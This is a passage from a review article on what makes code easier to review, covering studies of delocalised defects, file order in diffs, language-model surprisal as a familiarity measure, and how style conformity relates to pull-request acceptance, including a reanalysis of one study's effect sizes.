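The second function has a bug. It saves the discount but leaves the old price in `stored_prices`, so customers may go on paying the full amount. Each function looks fine on its own. If a pull request adds only `apply_discount`, the diff will not show the code that makes it wrong.

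In 1986, Stanley Letovsky and Elliot Soloway called this kind of arrangement a delocalised plan, in which the lines that carry out one idea are in distant parts of the program. They found that programmers who saw only one part tended to make plausible but sometimes wrong assumptions based on the code nearby.

Inspection experiments suggest that scattered information also makes defects harder to find. Alastair Dunsmore, Marc Roper and Murray Wood had students inspect object-oriented code, where a single operation often passes through several classes. The defects that were hard to find often depended on information from elsewhere in the program. The researchers later compared a checklist with two other reading methods, one that followed the dependencies between classes and one that followed typical uses of the program. The checklist worked best overall, although the other methods also had strengths.

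Memory is one likely reason for the difficulty, because a reviewer has to remember what one file does while reading another. *First Come First Served* describes an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which reviewers with greater working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task, were better at finding delocalised defects. Working memory was only weakly related to finding other kinds.

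A convention could reduce this burden. Suppose every function in the shop that affects a price ends by calling `forget_price(product_id)`. A reviewer who knows this rule can find the bug in `apply_discount` by checking its last line, while one who doesn't would still need to open `pricing.py`. This is perhaps the best argument that familiar structure could help reviewers find bugs as well as save them time, but testing it would require comparing reviewers who know such a rule with those who don't.

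There is little experimental evidence on whether to move code into separate functions at all. Chin and Holmes (2026), in *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”*, describe an experiment by Tempero and colleagues that compared a program divided into helper functions with descriptive names to a version that kept the code together and described the same blocks in comments. Tempero and colleagues did not find that the helper functions improved comprehension.

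Chin and Holmes point out that the comments and the function names gave readers the same explanation, which may have hidden any benefit of splitting the code into functions. A descriptive label may therefore matter more than whether the code is split. The experiment also can't show the benefit of helper functions that a reviewer has used for years and no longer needs to open.

Shorter functions are not necessarily easier to understand. Of the earlier studies that Chin and Holmes reviewed, some found that longer code was harder to understand, some found no effect and one found that it was easier. In the experiment by Lawrie and colleagues, participants described the longer functions better, at least among functions of 8 to 36 lines. Longer functions give the reader more to read but also more clues.

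### Placement in the architecture

In a project with clear layers, reviewers can use a file's location to decide what to check and what to assume. If only repositories may query the database, a reviewer looks closely at the queries in a repository and can assume a handler has none. A query in a handler takes longer to review because that assumption no longer holds, and it makes the assumption less safe for anyone who later reads other handlers.

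The best evidence on placement concerns only where a file appears in the list of changes. GitHub and Gerrit, another popular review tool, sort changed files alphabetically by path, so a project's folder names partly determine what reviewers see first. In the order-cancelling example, the service with the missing ownership check would appear after the handler.

In the experiment with two planted bugs, *First Come First Served* reports a clear effect of file position for one of them, an `if` statement that left out a case described in the documentation. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the bug, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last, a 64% reduction in the odds. The other bug was a missing `break` statement. Participants found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could easily be chance. On average, the first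 file was visible on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

The same researchers analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments. This held after they accounted for the size of each file's change, the number of people commenting and whether the file contained tests. The number of comments is a poor measure of defects found, but here the result is consistent with the experiment.

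*Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, and 58% of those who described their approach said they didn't review files in alphabetical order. Among GitHub users, 30% started with the most important code, such as the core logic, and 15% grouped files from the same module or feature. Reviewers can only do this if they can tell which files contain the important code and which belong together, and a familiar architecture should make that easier. In the survey, 28.5% of reviewers said they had difficulty keeping track of dependencies between files, and one described having to "cache the next 3-6 elements of my own order in my mind".

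These are self-reports, and people may not notice what affects them. In the experiment with planted bugs, 73% of participants said the position of the file with the `if` statement had not influenced whether they found the bug.

None of this tests whether code is easier to review in the layer where the reviewer expects it. The researchers wrote a change that belonged to no existing project, so that prior knowledge would not affect the results, and they avoided links between the two files with bugs. The experiment shows that position affects attention, but the participants had no familiar architecture to rely on. A direct test would need to measure how long reviewers who know a project take, and which defects they miss, when the same code is in the expected layer and when it is in an unexpected one.

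### Why the studies contradict one another

Chin and Holmes argue that many of the contradictions in this research come from how researchers design their experiments. One problem is that researchers measure different things. Some ask people how readable the code seems, which often doesn't match how well they understand it. Others measure how long people take, but in one pair of studies professionals took longer than students and also understood more. Using speed to measure understanding would have wrongly ranked the students higher.

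Which features appear to affect readability also depends on the statistical analysis. One team collected readability ratings for very short pieces of code and concluded that long lines and many names per line made code harder to read. A second team reanalysed the same ratings and found that a different set of measures, including the number of lines, predicted them better. A third analysis of the data singled out the number of names and assignments.

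Experiments also use very little code. In the studies that Chin and Holmes reviewed, no participant saw more than 16 pieces. To show why this matters, they measured 604,000 functions from 49 open-source projects in five programming languages. Java functions of up to 15 lines averaged 235 characters, with a standard deviation of 171. If a researcher picks 16 such functions at random, the standard error of their average length is

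$$\frac{171}{\sqrt{16}} \approx 43 \text{ characters}.$$

Two experiments using "short Java functions" could differ noticeably in how much there is to read, just by chance. The numbers of characters, names and possible paths through a function all rise strongly with its number of lines. These measures may appear to hardly matter in an experiment that fixes the number of lines, but may all appear to matter in one that lets it vary.

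Small samples cause a similar problem. In *Would a Rose by any Other Name Smell as Sweet?*, Al Madi and Zang tested whether similar names such as `i` and `j` make debugging harder than distinct ones such as `row` and `column`. In a pilot with 12 students, 33% fixed the bug with the similar names and 66% with the distinct ones. This difference, though large, was far from significant ($p = 0.56$), and the main experiment with 31 students found no significant difference either. Experiments this small could easily miss a real effect or exaggerate one.

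The criticism most relevant to structural familiarity is that participants usually don't know the code, whereas developers at work have usually seen the surrounding project before and have a reason to care about it. Experimenters often exclude prior knowledge on purpose because it varies from person to person and would obscure the effect they want to measure. But a study of a project's conventions needs to measure the effect of that knowledge. An experiment on people new to the project can show whether a name is informative, but not whether a particular reviewer expected it.

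Chin and Holmes have not shown that these problems caused the contradictions. They observed no readers and assumed that code in well-run projects is understandable because somebody had to review it. But an approval doesn't show how closely anyone read the code. Their measurements do show that code varies enough for small experiments to produce conflicting results by chance.

Naming has the strongest evidence. Lawrie and colleagues and Hofmeister and colleagues both found that full-word names worked better than single letters, in different tasks and with many professional participants, though the benefit is modest and other experiments found none. The only result here that bears directly on familiarity is also about naming, and it showed that training affected how fast people recognised camelCase names. For decomposition, there is reasonable evidence that scattering information makes defects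 harder to find, but very little on whether familiar helper functions make review easier. Placement has the weakest evidence, because the experiment on file order tested the layout of the review tool and not the architecture of the code.

This order is weak evidence of which layer matters most to a reviewer, because naming is easier to test than architecture. Researchers can rename the variables in a 15-line function in minutes and test it on anyone who programs. To test architecture, they would need a large codebase and enough people who already know it well. A database query in the wrong architectural layer may well slow a reviewer down more than a badly named variable, but nobody seems to have measured this.

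## Measuring how predictable code is to its reader

To test whether familiar code is easier to review, researchers need to score how familiar a change is. Most use a language model, which assigns a probability to each token (a word, a symbol or part of a word) given the tokens before it. If the model was trained on one project's code, a low-probability token is one that the project's developers would seldom have written there. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether such tokens also slow down a reviewer.

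### Surprisal and cross-entropy

The surprisal of a token $t_i$ is the negative logarithm of its probability in context:

$$s(t_i) = -\log_2 P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

With base 2 the unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Cross-entropy per token is the average surprisal over a piece of code with $N$ tokens:

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(t_i)$$

Suppose a model trained on the online shop's code assigns the four tokens of a short fragment probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Their surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 3 bits, for a total of 7 bits, or 1.75 per token. If the last token was the name `cancel` and the author writes `void` instead, with a probability of 1/64, the new token has a surprisal of 6 bits. The total rises to 10 bits, or 2.5 per token. Some studies report perplexity, which is $2^H$, where $H$ is the average surprisal per token. In this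 example, it rises from about 3.4 to 5.7.

In a change of realistic size, say 400 tokens, those 3 extra bits raise the average by less than 0.01 bits per token. The average for a whole change is therefore a poor guide to whether it contains one baffling name.

The simplest kind of language model, the n-gram model, counts token sequences in its training code. A 5-gram model estimates the next token from what followed the same four preceding tokens in that code, and reserves some probability for sequences that never occurred there. To measure how well a change fits a project, a researcher trains the model on the project's other files and computes the change's cross-entropy. The same function could score low against one company's code and high against another's. This makes cross-entropy a better candidate for measuring structural familiarity than ordinary readability formulas, which give a function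 the same score wherever it appears.

### How Naturalize learns a project's conventions

Allamanis, Barr and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Natural Coding Conventions*, turned this idea into a tool called Naturalize. One of their examples is a class that a Microsoft developer submitted for review. It worked, but the reviewer thought the parameter names `res` and `str` were uninformative, and the author changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings`. Naturalize can suggest such changes before a reviewer has to. For a name, it works as follows:

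1. It finds every place in the snippet that uses the name.
2. It takes the few tokens around each use and searches the rest of the project for the same surroundings with a different name in the middle. These other names become the candidates.
3. It substitutes each candidate throughout the snippet and scores the result $y$ with a model $P_A$ trained on the project $A$:

$$s(y, P_A) = \frac{1}{N}\log P_A(y)$$

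4. It offers only the candidates that beat the original name's score by a set margin. If the original ranks first, it suggests nothing.

The score in step 3 is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, so a higher score means more typical code. For formatting, the tool turns spaces, indentation and line breaks into tokens, replaces all names with a generic name, and ranks the alternatives the same way.

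A tool like this could easily replace every distinctive name with a bland one. To prevent that, Allamanis and colleagues converted all names that occur only once in the training code into a single placeholder, which the tool ranks alongside the other candidates. If the placeholder ranks first, that indicates developers usually write a one-off name in that position, so the tool keeps the existing name. Even so, it proposed more common names for about 20% of the names that were missing from its training code.

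The researchers tested Naturalize on ten popular Java projects by training it on all files but one and checking whether it could recover the names in the remaining file. When it made suggestions in half of the possible places, its top suggestions were correct 94% of the time. For formatting, the figure was 98%.

Detecting code that breaks a convention was harder. The researchers altered one name or one piece of spacing in some methods and left others untouched. When set to reject at most 5% of the untouched methods, the tool caught 40% of the altered ones. This may be a hard test, since a method with one small alteration still looks much like the rest of the project. But it is closer to a reviewer's task than recovering names that already fit.

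Allamanis and colleagues also submitted 18 patches based on the tool's suggestions to five projects, which accepted 14. The developers of JUnit, a testing framework, rejected a change from `e` to `t` because they thought the project should consistently use `e`. The researchers then pointed out the places where it used `t`, and the developers changed those instead. The tool had learnt the naming patterns in the project's code, which differed from the convention its developers had in mind, and a reviewer could expect either.

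To find out how much conventions matter in review, Allamanis and colleagues read 169 randomly chosen reviews at Microsoft. Reviewers commented on conventions in 38% of them, on naming in 24%, and on formatting in 9%. By comparison, only 4% of 1,000 commit messages from open-source projects mentioned changes made to follow conventions. Reviewers do spend some effort on conventions, but the 38% includes reviews with only one short remark about them, so the figure does not measure how much time they spend.

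### Response times and preferences

If surprisal reflects human effort, people should take longer to understand the more surprising of two equivalent pieces of code. Casalnuovo, Devanbu and Morgan (2020) tested this in *Does Surprisal Predict Code Comprehension Difficulty?* with 64 lines from open-source Java projects. They rewrote each line without changing its result, by swapping operands or by adding or removing optional parentheses. For example, `x >= width / 3 * 2` became `x >= 2 * width / 3`. Rewriting raised the surprisal of half the lines and lowered that of the other half.

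The researchers recruited participants online. Each participant saw one version of 32 of the lines, along with values for the variables, and worked out the result. The analysis covered the 111 people who got at least 20 answers right. Correct answers took an estimated 21.8 seconds for the less surprising version and 23.3 seconds for the other, about 7% longer. The effect was clearer when people typed an answer than when they chose between true and false, where it was not significant on its own.

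The accuracy result was inconclusive. The odds of a correct answer were about 19% lower for the more surprising version, but the 95% interval ran from 43% lower to 16% higher. The experiment gives some evidence that predictable code saves time, but it doesn't show whether people make fewer mistakes with it.

Changing `hours * 60 * 60` to `60 * hours * 60` raised the surprisal and added 22.5 seconds to the median time, as the theory predicts, but some other changes went strongly against the trend. Adding parentheses around a condition in an unusual loop also raised the surprisal, yet people answered 26.1 seconds faster. Removing the first pair of parentheses from `(2.0 / sampleSize) * (prediction - lb)` lowered the surprisal, but the share of correct answers also fell, from 93.1% to 57.1%. Optional parentheses can be improbable and still help, because readers don't have to remember the order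 of operations. Reordering an expression can also make the mental arithmetic harder, so broken expectations may not explain all of the 22.5 seconds.

*Do Programmers Prefer Predictable Expressions in Code?* (Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) asked two groups of programmers, one of 60 and one of 59, to choose between original lines of Java and equivalent rewrites. The first group preferred the line with lower surprisal under an n-gram model 61.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The second group preferred the line with lower surprisal under a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's assistants, 66.6% of the time. In the second group, each extra bit of surprisal in the rewrite multiplied the odds of preferring the original by 1.11.

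Parentheses were again an exception, at least in the first group, which tended to prefer more of them regardless of the model's score. The survey also defined the preferred line as the one people would rather write or find easier to read, so the answers may partly reflect writing habits.

An analysis of existing code in the preference study showed how much habits depend on the file. For arithmetic expressions in Java, a general n-gram model rated the original order about 1.7 times as probable as the swapped one. When the model also used recent code from the same file, this ratio rose to about eight. A measure of familiarity should therefore probably use nearby code as well as the project as a whole.

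### Eye movements

When people read ordinary prose, they look longer at surprising words and more often jump back to earlier text. Dodd, Reese and Morgan (2024) looked for the same pattern in code in *Investigating the Relationship Between Surprisal and Processing in Programming Languages*. They used existing eye-movement recordings of 147 programmers reading short Java programs, and calculated the surprisal of each token with Codex, an OpenAI model for code.

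Surprisal had no reliable effect on how long people looked at a token, either at first or in total. Each additional unit of surprisal lowered the odds of jumping back after first reading a token by about 9%, the opposite of the effect in prose. The type of token mattered more than surprisal, with people spending longer on tokens such as variable names than on the language's fixed keywords.

Dodd and colleagues suggest that programmers who see something unexpected may read a few tokens further to make sense of it before they look back. For example, someone who sees `1 + i` instead of the usual `i + 1` might finish reading the expression first. Programmers also look back for many other reasons, such as finding where a variable got its value, so looking back is a less useful sign of difficulty in code than in prose.

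One result suggested that expectations depend on experience. Participants with high expertise in Java were less likely to skip surprising tokens, while those with low expertise were more likely to skip them. The effects were small, but they fit the idea that only experienced readers know what usually comes next.

The results on time need not contradict those of the earlier experiment. Casalnuovo and colleagues compared two versions of the same expression and chose pairs with large differences in surprisal. Dodd and colleagues had to compare different tokens within a couple of simple programs, where surprisal varied little. This is probably the main reason they found no effect on time, since differences in the tokens' length and purpose could easily hide an effect as small as the 7% found between carefully matched versions.

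The two studies also measured different things, and neither involved code review. Response time includes all the thinking a person does before answering, while fixation time counts only the time spent looking at a particular token. A reader could glance at an odd expression and then work it out while looking somewhere else. The eye tracker was imprecise for single tokens, partly because participants had no headrest.

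### What newer models add

Surprisal works better for short passages that are known to confuse people. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) used eye-movement recordings and scalp-electrode measurements of brain activity from 24 programmers reading small Java snippets in confusing and clean versions. For example, `int R = 3 + V1++;` changes `V1` in the middle of a calculation, while the clean version changes it in a separate statement.

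The researchers measured a brain response that typically follows something unexpected but plausible. They compared its strength with the highest perplexity in the same passage, according to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much larger and newer model than those in the 2020 experiments. The correlation was 0.47 for the confusing versions and 0.05 for the clean ones. (Abdelsalam and colleagues also cite the 2020 timing experiment as showing lower accuracy for surprising code, which is more than its result supports.)

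The second correlation may be more relevant to conventions, because code that merely breaks a convention will usually look more like the clean snippets than the confusing ones. The correlation in the clean snippets rose to 0.31 when the researchers used peaks in perplexity to choose which passages to examine, so perplexity may also help to find trouble spots in ordinary code.

Perplexity has not predicted how hard whole functions are to understand. In *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?*, Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026) compared perplexity with people's answers to questions about 50 Java methods and with their predictions of what 20 other functions would output. The correlations with difficulty were 0.18 and 0.26, and neither was significant.

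Their third test used 171 changes from real code reviews. Reviewers had requested each change to make the code easier to understand, and the developers had accepted it. If perplexity tracked understandability, the code should usually have had higher perplexity before the change than after it. It did in only 47% of cases, about what chance would give.

Rong and colleagues found several likely causes. Rare names, unusual constants and even punctuation can produce huge spikes in perplexity without being hard to understand. Tokens near the start of a function also get high perplexity because little context precedes them. People disagreed too. For half of the 50 methods, 40% to 60% of the answers were correct, so it was unclear whether those methods were easy or hard. The choice of model also mattered. In a subset of 12 functions, the correlation between median perplexity and difficulty ranged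 from −0.06 to −0.64 across models, all in the wrong direction.

These results are a good reason not to use a general model's average as a measure of how hard code is to understand. They are weaker evidence against measuring fit with a project, because the models had not been trained specifically on the projects the code came from.

### Whose expectations the score reflects

A model trained on a project has learnt from all of its files, but a reviewer may know a few of them well and have never opened the rest. The order-cancelling function would get the same score whether its reviewer had worked on the shop's code for ten years or was the contractor on their first day. Researchers have used cross-entropy to compare accepted with rejected pull requests and to search for buggy lines, but neither use measures how familiar the code is to a particular person.

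A model that predicts code more accurately does not necessarily reflect how people read it more accurately. Abdelsalam and colleagues cite research on ordinary language that found that, beyond a certain size, larger models matched human reading less well. They got similar results from several smaller code models, but did not look for a size beyond which the match worsens.

AI-written code in the training data can also make familiarity scores misleading. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports that n-gram models trained on AI-written code predicted human code poorly, with perplexities of 88 to 89 for Python, 45 to 55 for Java and 96 to 143 for C. If assistants write much of a project, a model trained on it will increasingly reflect the assistants' habits. The model could then score new AI-written changes as highly familiar even if the reviewer has barely read the earlier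 ones.

One remedy would be to train or prompt the model with only the files a given reviewer has written or reviewed. Abdelsalam and colleagues suggest something similar, adding a programmer's experience to the model's context, but did not test it. To validate such a score, researchers would need to check whether it predicts that reviewer's active minutes better than a score based on the whole project does.

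### Scoring the architecture

Token scores also miss much of what makes a structure unfamiliar. The direct-query version of the cancelling function calls `db.fetch_one`, which is normal in the shop's repositories but not in its handlers. A 5-gram model uses only the four preceding tokens, so it would give the call about the same probability in either place. A newer model could also use the file's path and neighbouring files, but an average over the whole change would still mix the misplaced query's score with those of names and punctuation.

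Token scores can sometimes reveal a missing step, though. The layered version calls `require_status` where the shop's other service functions call `require_owner`, so a model trained on the shop's code would probably give that token a high surprisal. A tool that marked the token could point the reviewer to the missing ownership check, even if the change scored as very familiar overall.

Some recent benchmarks for AI-generated software score structure directly. *Contract-Coding* (2026) compares the set of file paths in a generated repository, $F_{gen}$, with the set in a reference repository, $F_{ref}$:

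$$S_{arch} = \frac{2\,|F_{gen} \cap F_{ref}|}{|F_{gen}| + |F_{ref}|}$$

We could apply the same formula to a single change. The layered version of the cancelling function touches two files, and the direct-query version touches one of them. With the layered version as the reference, the direct-query version scores $2 \times 1 / (1 + 2) \approx 0.67$. But a version that put the database query in the service file would score a perfect 1, despite breaking the rule that only repositories access the database.

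Other benchmarks examine more than file paths. *EvoCodeAgent* (2026) compares a generated repository's planned structure with one extracted from the real repository's syntax. *Benchmarking Requirement-to-Architecture Generation with Hybrid Evaluation* (2026) checks whether each component is in the correct layer and whether the right components are connected. It also lets one component in the reference match several in the generated design, or the reverse, which is useful for comparing designs that divide the system differently.

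A separate structural score may not always add much to a word-based one. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) found that entropy measured from the code's structure correlated highly with entropy measured from its words. However, it used a different kind of structural measure, which did not check a design against a project's layers.

The three benchmarks compare a design with a reference answer, which may not be the design that a reviewer expects. Researchers could instead compare the design with the reviewer's own expectation. Gonçalves and colleagues observed reviewers imagining a solution to compare with the code, so an experiment could ask reviewers, before they open the diff, to sketch the files, functions and calls they expect. How closely the change matches the sketch would measure structural familiarity for that reviewer. Sketching might also make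 reviewers more likely to notice a missing step, so the experiment would need a comparison group that reviews the same change without sketching first.

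## Style conformity and review outcomes in human-written pull requests

Reviewers commented on conventions in more than a third of the Microsoft reviews that Allamanis and colleagues read. If these comments reflect real effort, pull requests that match a project's style should get through review faster and more often than others. Researchers have looked for this pattern in tens of thousands of changes, using open-source projects' public records of which pull requests were merged and when. They have generally found it, but it is weak, and much of it may come from how large the changes were and who wrote them.

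### What maintainers say they look for

*Work Practices and Challenges in Pull-Based Development* (Gousios, Zaidman and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 749 people who decide whether to accept pull requests, mostly for busy GitHub projects. When they picked their top three from a list of common reasons for rejecting a pull request, 85% chose poor technical quality, 55% chose failing tests and 48% chose breaking the project's conventions. Style also ranked near the top when they described in their own words how they judge a contribution.

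Many of these respondents meant more than formatting. Some checked whether a change used the project's internal interfaces in the accepted way, and one wanted new code to "follow the total and functional style of the rest of the codebase". This is close to structural familiarity, but the survey doesn't show how much of the 48% concerned architecture rather than formatting.

Some maintainers told Gousios and colleagues that when a change breaks a convention, they discuss the problem with the contributor and put off the decision until it is fixed, instead of rejecting the change outright. A style problem can therefore add a round of review to a pull request that is still merged, so rejection rates don't reflect all of the extra review work.

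### Scoring 50,092 pull requests

The most detailed attempt to measure the effect is by Zou, Xuan and colleagues (2019), in *How does code style inconsistency affect pull request integration?* They scored 50,092 closed pull requests from 117 Java projects on 37 yes-or-no criteria that appear in both Google's and Oracle's style guides, such as whether every line is at most 100 characters long and whether the file is free of tabs.

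The researchers did not penalise a pull request simply for violating a criterion, because the project might violate it everywhere. Instead, they ran a style checker on each changed file before and after the change. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the original file violates criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $m_i$ be the same for the modified file. The file is inconsistent on that criterion if the two differ:

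$$e_i = o_i \oplus m_i$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "one or the other, but not both". A pull request gets one point for each criterion on which at least one of its files is inconsistent, so its score ranges from 0 to 37. For example, a pull request that adds the first tab to one file and the first overlong line to two others scores 2.

The median score was 1, and at least a quarter of the pull requests scored 0, though the highest score was 28. Line length was the most common problem, affecting almost 30% of pull requests. The share of pull requests that scored 0 ranged from 16% in one project to 79% in another. Of the 20 projects with the highest shares of 0 scores, 17 had a written style policy or a style checker, but so did most of all 117 projects.

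Zou and colleagues then used regression models to relate the score to whether maintainers merged the pull request and how long it stayed open. The models also included the number of files changed, the average size of the commits, four facts about the project, and the contributor's previous merged pull requests and reported issues. In a typical project, the model predicts about an 88% chance of merging for an average pull request and about 85% for one whose inconsistency is one standard deviation higher. More inconsistent pull requests also took longer to close.

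The contributor's track record mattered more than style, with a coefficient for previously merged pull requests about three times as large. Yet the maintainers in the 2014 survey had ranked track record low among their reasons for accepting a change. Either they underestimated its influence, or people with many merged pull requests submit better ones.

To express the size of the style effect, Zou and colleagues used Cohen's $f^2$:

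$$f^2 = \frac{R^2_{AB} - R^2_B}{1 - R^2_{AB}}$$

Here $R^2_B$ is the share of the variation in outcomes that the other factors explain, and $R^2_{AB}$ is the share explained once style is added. The reported $f^2$ is 3.11% for merging and 4.82% for closing time. On Cohen's scale, an effect is small from 2%, medium from 15% and large from 35%, so both effects are small.

### How much of the effect is size

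Even these small figures are probably too high. One reason is a slip in the calculation. There are two versions of $R^2$ for this kind of model. The marginal version counts only the measured factors, while the conditional version also counts unexplained differences between projects. Zou and colleagues say they use the marginal version, but the numbers they put into the formula are conditional. With the marginal values from their own tables, the result for merging is

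$$\frac{0.168 - 0.155}{1 - 0.168} \approx 1.6\%,$$

which is below the threshold for a small effect. For closing time it is about 4.0%, still small.

The other, more serious reason is that inconsistency correlated with size, at 0.74 for the number of files changed and 0.68 for average commit size. Some of this follows from the scoring rule, because one inconsistent file is enough to earn a point on a criterion. If each changed file had a 1% chance of being inconsistent on any given criterion, a pull request with four files, the median in this dataset, would score about 1.5 on average. One with 40 files, roughly the mean, would score about 12, even if its author was no more careless. Large pull requests may well take longer to close and fail more often for reasons unrelated to style.

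Because size and style overlap so much, Zou and colleagues removed the shared part from the two size measures. They left the style score whole, so whatever size and style explained jointly counted as an effect of style. Removing the shared part from the style score instead would have made more sense, because touching more files raises that score, while style inconsistencies don't increase the number of files touched.

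The published coefficients are enough to undo this choice approximately. Let $s$ be the style score, $z_1$ the number of files and $z_2$ the average commit size, all measured in standard deviations. The model estimated a coefficient $a$ for style, and coefficients $b_1$ and $b_2$ for what was left of the size measures. Rearranging the terms gives the coefficient that style would have had next to the full size measures:

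$$a s + b_1(z_1 - 0.74s) + b_2(z_2 - 0.68s) = (a - 0.74b_1 - 0.68b_2)\,s + b_1 z_1 + b_2 z_2$$

For closing time, this is $0.188 - 0.74 \times 0.064 - 0.68 \times 0.072 \approx 0.09$. For merging, it is about −0.14 instead of −0.276.

| Outcome | Published $f^2$ | $f^2$ from marginal values | Published style coefficient | Style coefficient with size held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 3.11% | 1.6% | −0.276 | −0.14 |
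| Closing time | 4.82% | 4.0% | 0.188 | 0.09 |

About half of each coefficient remains. With one standard deviation more inconsistency, the chance of merging now falls from 88% to 86%, instead of to 85%. $f^2$ drops much more, because most of the variation in style scores is correlated with size. For closing time, style alone has an $f^2$ of roughly 0.4% at most. These are estimates from rounded figures, and exact values would require reanalyzing the data. But they suggest that style, as measured here, had very little influence of its own.

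### What the 37 criteria leave out

These 37 criteria hardly measure structural familiarity, so a weak effect of the criteria doesn't mean that structural familiarity has a weak effect. Eighteen concern formatting, eight concern comments, and seven concern only the form of names, such as whether a method's name is in camelCase. The researchers call the other four "structure", but these cover things like blank lines and import statements.

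To explain why style matters, the researchers quote a reviewer who asked a contributor not to use single-letter variables: "Looking at code I have no clue what n means". None of the 37 criteria would catch this, because `n` is a valid camelCase name.

The equivalent criteria for Python would give both versions of the online shop's cancelling function a score of 0, since both have tidy indentation, short lines and names in the usual form. The criteria would not cover the database query in the handler or the switch from "cancel order" to "void purchase". The scoring also excludes files that a pull request creates, where a contributor has the most freedom to depart from the project's architecture.

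The scoring can also misclassify changes. A contributor who removes the last tab from a file gets a point for inconsistency, just like one who adds the first, while someone who adds a tenth tab gets none. Zou and colleagues mention another case, in which a project allows lines of 140 characters and a contributor writes one of 200. The change counts as consistent because both lengths exceed the 100-character criterion. Such errors usually make a real effect harder to detect, so they partly offset the overestimate from size.

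Another problem is that Zou and colleagues collected the pull requests after they had closed, so the code they scored would normally include corrections that reviewers had asked for. A contributor whose code broke several conventions might have fixed every violation before the merge and ended up with a score of 0. Merged pull requests therefore look more conforming than they were when submitted, and the scores don't reflect the review round that the corrections took. Scoring the first submitted version would avoid both problems.

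### Likeness to the project and fixed rules

Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli (2015), in *Will they like this?*, measured a broader kind of conformity. They used a language model's cross-entropy to score how closely contributions to open-source projects resembled each project's existing code. Rejected changes were significantly less similar to the project than accepted ones. Less similar changes were also more likely to be reviewed thoroughly, and thoroughness is closer to review cost than anything Zou and colleagues measured.

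This kind of score can reflect names and idioms as well as layout, so it comes closer to what the surveyed maintainers described, but it also reflects what a change does. A pull request that adds a feature unlike anything in the project will contain unfamiliar names and calls even if it follows the project's conventions. Maintainers might reject it because they don't want the feature, or review it thoroughly because new features are risky. "Significantly" also means only that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and a small difference can be significant if the sample is large.

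Breaking general rules seems to matter less than differing from the project's existing code. In *Does code quality affect pull request acceptance?*, Lenarduzzi, Nikkola and colleagues (2021) ran PMD, a rule-based checker for Java code, on 36,344 pull requests from 28 projects. Its rules cover coding style as well as problems such as overlong methods and classes that do too much. PMD found 4.7 million violations, an average of about 129 per pull request. Using standard statistical tests and several machine-learning models, the researchers found no effect of these violations on acceptance.

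The two results are compatible. If a project's code breaks a PMD rule throughout, its maintainers have no reason to reject a pull request that breaks it too, and might even object to one that doesn't. PMD's lowest priority level, which covers matters such as consistent naming, did not come up in the 28 projects. Lenarduzzi and colleagues therefore provide evidence about general quality rules, but hardly any about whether a change fits the code around it.

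Lenarduzzi and colleagues may also have understated the role of quality. They counted a pull request as accepted only if it was marked as merged or a commit to the main branch had closed it. By this count, the popular Java projects Spring Boot and Netty accepted only 8% and 16% of their pull requests. In their own data, Zou and colleagues found that maintainers had actually merged about a quarter of the pull requests that GitHub displayed as unmerged. If Lenarduzzi and colleagues labelled many accepted changes as rejected, the accepted and rejected groups would look more alike in quality than they were.

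### Who submits and who decides

Some of the best predictors of whether a pull request is merged are not properties of the code. In *Pull Request Decisions Explained*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues combined factors from earlier research in an analysis of 3.3 million pull requests from 11,230 projects, and found that a small number of factors explain the decisions. The most important was whether the submitter also made the decision, which happened in 44% of the pull requests.

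Self-merged pull requests can bias any study that treats a merge as a reviewer's decision. Core developers who merge their own work probably know the project's conventions, and they don't have to wait for anyone. If a dataset includes many such pull requests, conformity will appear to speed up review even where no one else reviewed the code. Zou and colleagues did not include in their models whether developers merged their own pull requests.

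Zhang and colleagues' results do not rule out an influence of style, because their 95 factors include the contributor's country, personality traits and number of followers but no measure of style or of similarity to the project. The ranking of factors also varies between studies. Gousios and colleagues point to two earlier analyses that found similar effects but very different leading factors. In one, the leading factor was recent activity in the part of the project that the change touched, and in the other it was the social distance between contributor and maintainer.

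### Mixed styles within a project

If reviewers find unfamiliar style tiring, a project with many clashing styles should do worse even when no single pull request stands out. NUS Computing's *Can I Touch Your Code?* (2026) summarises a study of 1,817 JavaScript projects on GitHub that tested this. Wang's list of publications gives the full title of the paper, by Zhiyi Wang, Steven Johnson and Jungpil Hahn, as *Can I Touch Your Code? The Effects of Programming Style in Open Source Collaboration*. An earlier conference paper by Wang and Hahn, *The Effects of Programming Style on Open Source Collaboration* (2017), proposed a measure of programming style.

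For each of more than five million files, the researchers recorded dozens of style attributes, including indentation, naming and the kinds of loop used. They then calculated two kinds of inconsistency for each project every month: how much styles clashed within a file, and how much they varied between files. Projects with more of either kind changed fewer lines, closed fewer issues and merged fewer pull requests. NUS Computing reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

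Modularity, or dividing a program into parts that depend little on one another, reduced the harm from style differences between files but not within a file. We would expect this if the harm comes from reading mixed styles, because people working on one module seldom need to read the others but must read the file they are editing. The pattern is also weak evidence that general disorder in badly run projects doesn't explain all of the harm. Inconsistency did more harm in projects where developers mostly worked alone, each building on code that others had left.

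For assistants, this suggests that matching the file or module they are changing matters more than matching a project-wide average. But the study measured how much work got done, and review is only one part of that. Even the monthly number of merged pull requests depends on how many were submitted. The causation could also run the other way, since a project that is losing its maintainers might make less progress and also stop enforcing its style. A written coding standard was in place in only about 27% of the monthly observations.

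### The reviewer's experience with the files

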